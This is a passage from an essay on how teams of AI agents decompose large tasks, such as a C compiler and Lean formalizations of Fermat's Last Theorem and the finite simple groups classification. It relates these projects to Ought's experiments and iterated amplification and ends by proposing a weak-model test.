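Large programming projects show how teams work when they can share context. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents worked on one codebase without active human help and wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system. This took nearly 2,000 sessions, an average of about fifty lines of the final program per session. Harth had guessed that isolated amateurs writing fifty lines an hour would slow down badly as a program grew. Unlike those amateurs, the agents could see the program as it grew.

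The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes a stricter division of labor. Planner agents split a goal into smaller and smaller tasks without writing any code, and cheaper worker agents carry out those tasks without doing any planning. Cursor, a maker of programming tools, used this system to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, and every version passed all the tests in a hidden suite.

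An earlier version of Cursor's system was slowed by conflicting edits. Cursor also ran into a problem that Vaniver had predicted for isolated branches, where two planners would unknowingly build the same idea in different places and in incompatible ways. To fix this, Cursor had agents record their decisions in shared documents and link the code to those documents, so the compiler could check the links. It also gave every agent a short guide that the agents kept up to date. Cursor thus made the tree work by adding the shared memory that Ought's workspace leaves out.

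Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers some support for the tree itself. Agents work together efficiently when each treats another as a tool, with a defined request and reply, and struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived equals with their own goals. But OpenAI has been training its models to work as equals. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the company sometimes trains them alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages, and they form their own structures for each task. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days.

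### Proofs by a thousand agents

Some of the most impressive decompositions of 2026 are formal proofs. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, in 129 pages. Dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to rewrite a simplified version of his argument in Lean, proving about 30,000 intermediate theorems and writing 13 million lines.

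Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The work succeeded after a move to Prove2Me, a platform from the Columbia University group DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could split any statement into smaller ones, and others could see which unproved pieces were ready to work on. Each statement also had a plain-language description, so agents could search for existing results.

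People contributed little to this run beyond the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional remarks about priorities. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with extracts from the agents' reasoning, shows how the agents dealt with badly chosen subproblems. One agent had estimated that a lemma would take days, but it was nearly as hard as the problem it came from. A second agent noticed that proving it would require Ribet's level-lowering theorem, one of the deepest results in the argument, which was expected to take months in the project's plan. The second agent then found that the general lemma wasn't needed for the curve in Wiles's proof.

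Agents usually also checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several false ones. Lean rejects faulty proofs but doesn't flag false statements, so without this check an agent could waste days trying to prove one.

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. A thousand agents, one leading the other 999, finished in 28.7 hours. They used a third of the first run's output tokens and produced a proof one-seventh as long. The agents shared a database for tasks and notes and a store of finished code, and Lean checked every proof they submitted.

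The people who set up the run made the first split by supplying 60 statements, the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also supplied the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The agents decided how to divide the work below that level. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a Russian press report, describes how they did it. The lead agent first put 16 or 17 helpers on each statement. After 27 minutes they had proved three. The helpers judged 47 of the others too hard for the time available, so the lead set those aside and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten. The agents proved those ten within about 70 minutes of the start.

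Later, helpers began to create subtasks and pick them up without waiting for orders. The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1 per cent chance of completion. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it. They built a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep and finished Langlands–Tunnell after 28.4 hours. The overall theorem was finished 18 minutes later.

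This is a real decomposition. It is deep, and the workers found most of it. But they were rebuilding a proof that mathematicians had published three decades earlier, and a sister project had just finished a formal version. The run tests how well agents can break a known large step into small ones.

The same is true of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. Staff had a larger part in this project than in the Fermat runs, and mathematicians had already done the coarse splitting over the course of a century. Axiom used a looser hierarchy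 when it then formalised the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry. In Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, a staff member says that the agents found their own tasks and worked out what they could do in parallel.

### What the settings allow anyone to conclude

None of these projects used the conditions that Ought set for people, and each relaxed different ones.

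| Result | Smallest worker | What it could see | Who chose the split | What checked the pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | One call to a 2023 model | One subquestion | The model, after 14 examples | Nothing |
| Meyerson and colleagues | One call to a small model | The strategy, the position and the last move | The experimenters | Votes from further calls |
| *Recursive Language Models* | One call to a model | A piece of the text | The model, sometimes with hints | The model that made the call |
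| Cohere's teams | An agent, strong or cheap | Its subtask and the shared files | The lead agent | Other agents, then hidden tests |
| Second Fermat run | A leading model working as an agent | Shared notes, tasks and finished proofs | People for 59 milestones, agents below | Lean |

The Fermat proofs are good evidence for the existence version in mathematics, because a person can check any single step of a formal proof, even if nobody could check them all. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes an extreme case, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced with Claude in November 2026. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read.

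These proofs also show that a team can find such a decomposition when its workers are among the strongest models available, can read one another's work and learn at once whether a piece is right. These conditions all help with the problems Ought's volunteers couldn't overcome. A shared database reduces what gets lost between workers, and Lean stops an error in one branch from reaching the next. The agents can also take much larger steps than a newcomer with fifteen minutes. Even ten levels below Langlands–Tunnell, the pieces still took work from a leading model, so a successful tree of agents doesn't imply that a tree of people with the same number of levels would succeed.

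The experiments with small, isolated workers have the opposite gap. The million-move puzzle and the long-text tests limited what each worker saw and got reliable answers, but the way to split the problem was either given or obvious. None of these studies combined a weak worker, a short message, no outside checker and a problem whose pieces are hard to find. Iterated amplification needs the hypothesis to hold under all four conditions, because it is meant to judge things that no checker exists for, such as whether a business plan is predatory.

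A developer could set up that combination cheaply by using a weak model in place of the person. The model would get a few hundred words per call and no shared files. The questions would be well beyond what it can answer alone, but an expert would already know the answers. In one arm, the weak model would choose its own subquestions, and in the other, a strong model would choose them. If only the second arm succeeded, useful subquestions would exist but the weak model would be unable to find them, as Harth predicts for people. If both arms failed, the strong model might still have missed a good way to split the questions. Even after a clear success, applying the result to people would need a further argument, since a weak model can read a thousand pages without getting bored and may be fooled by things that no person would believe.
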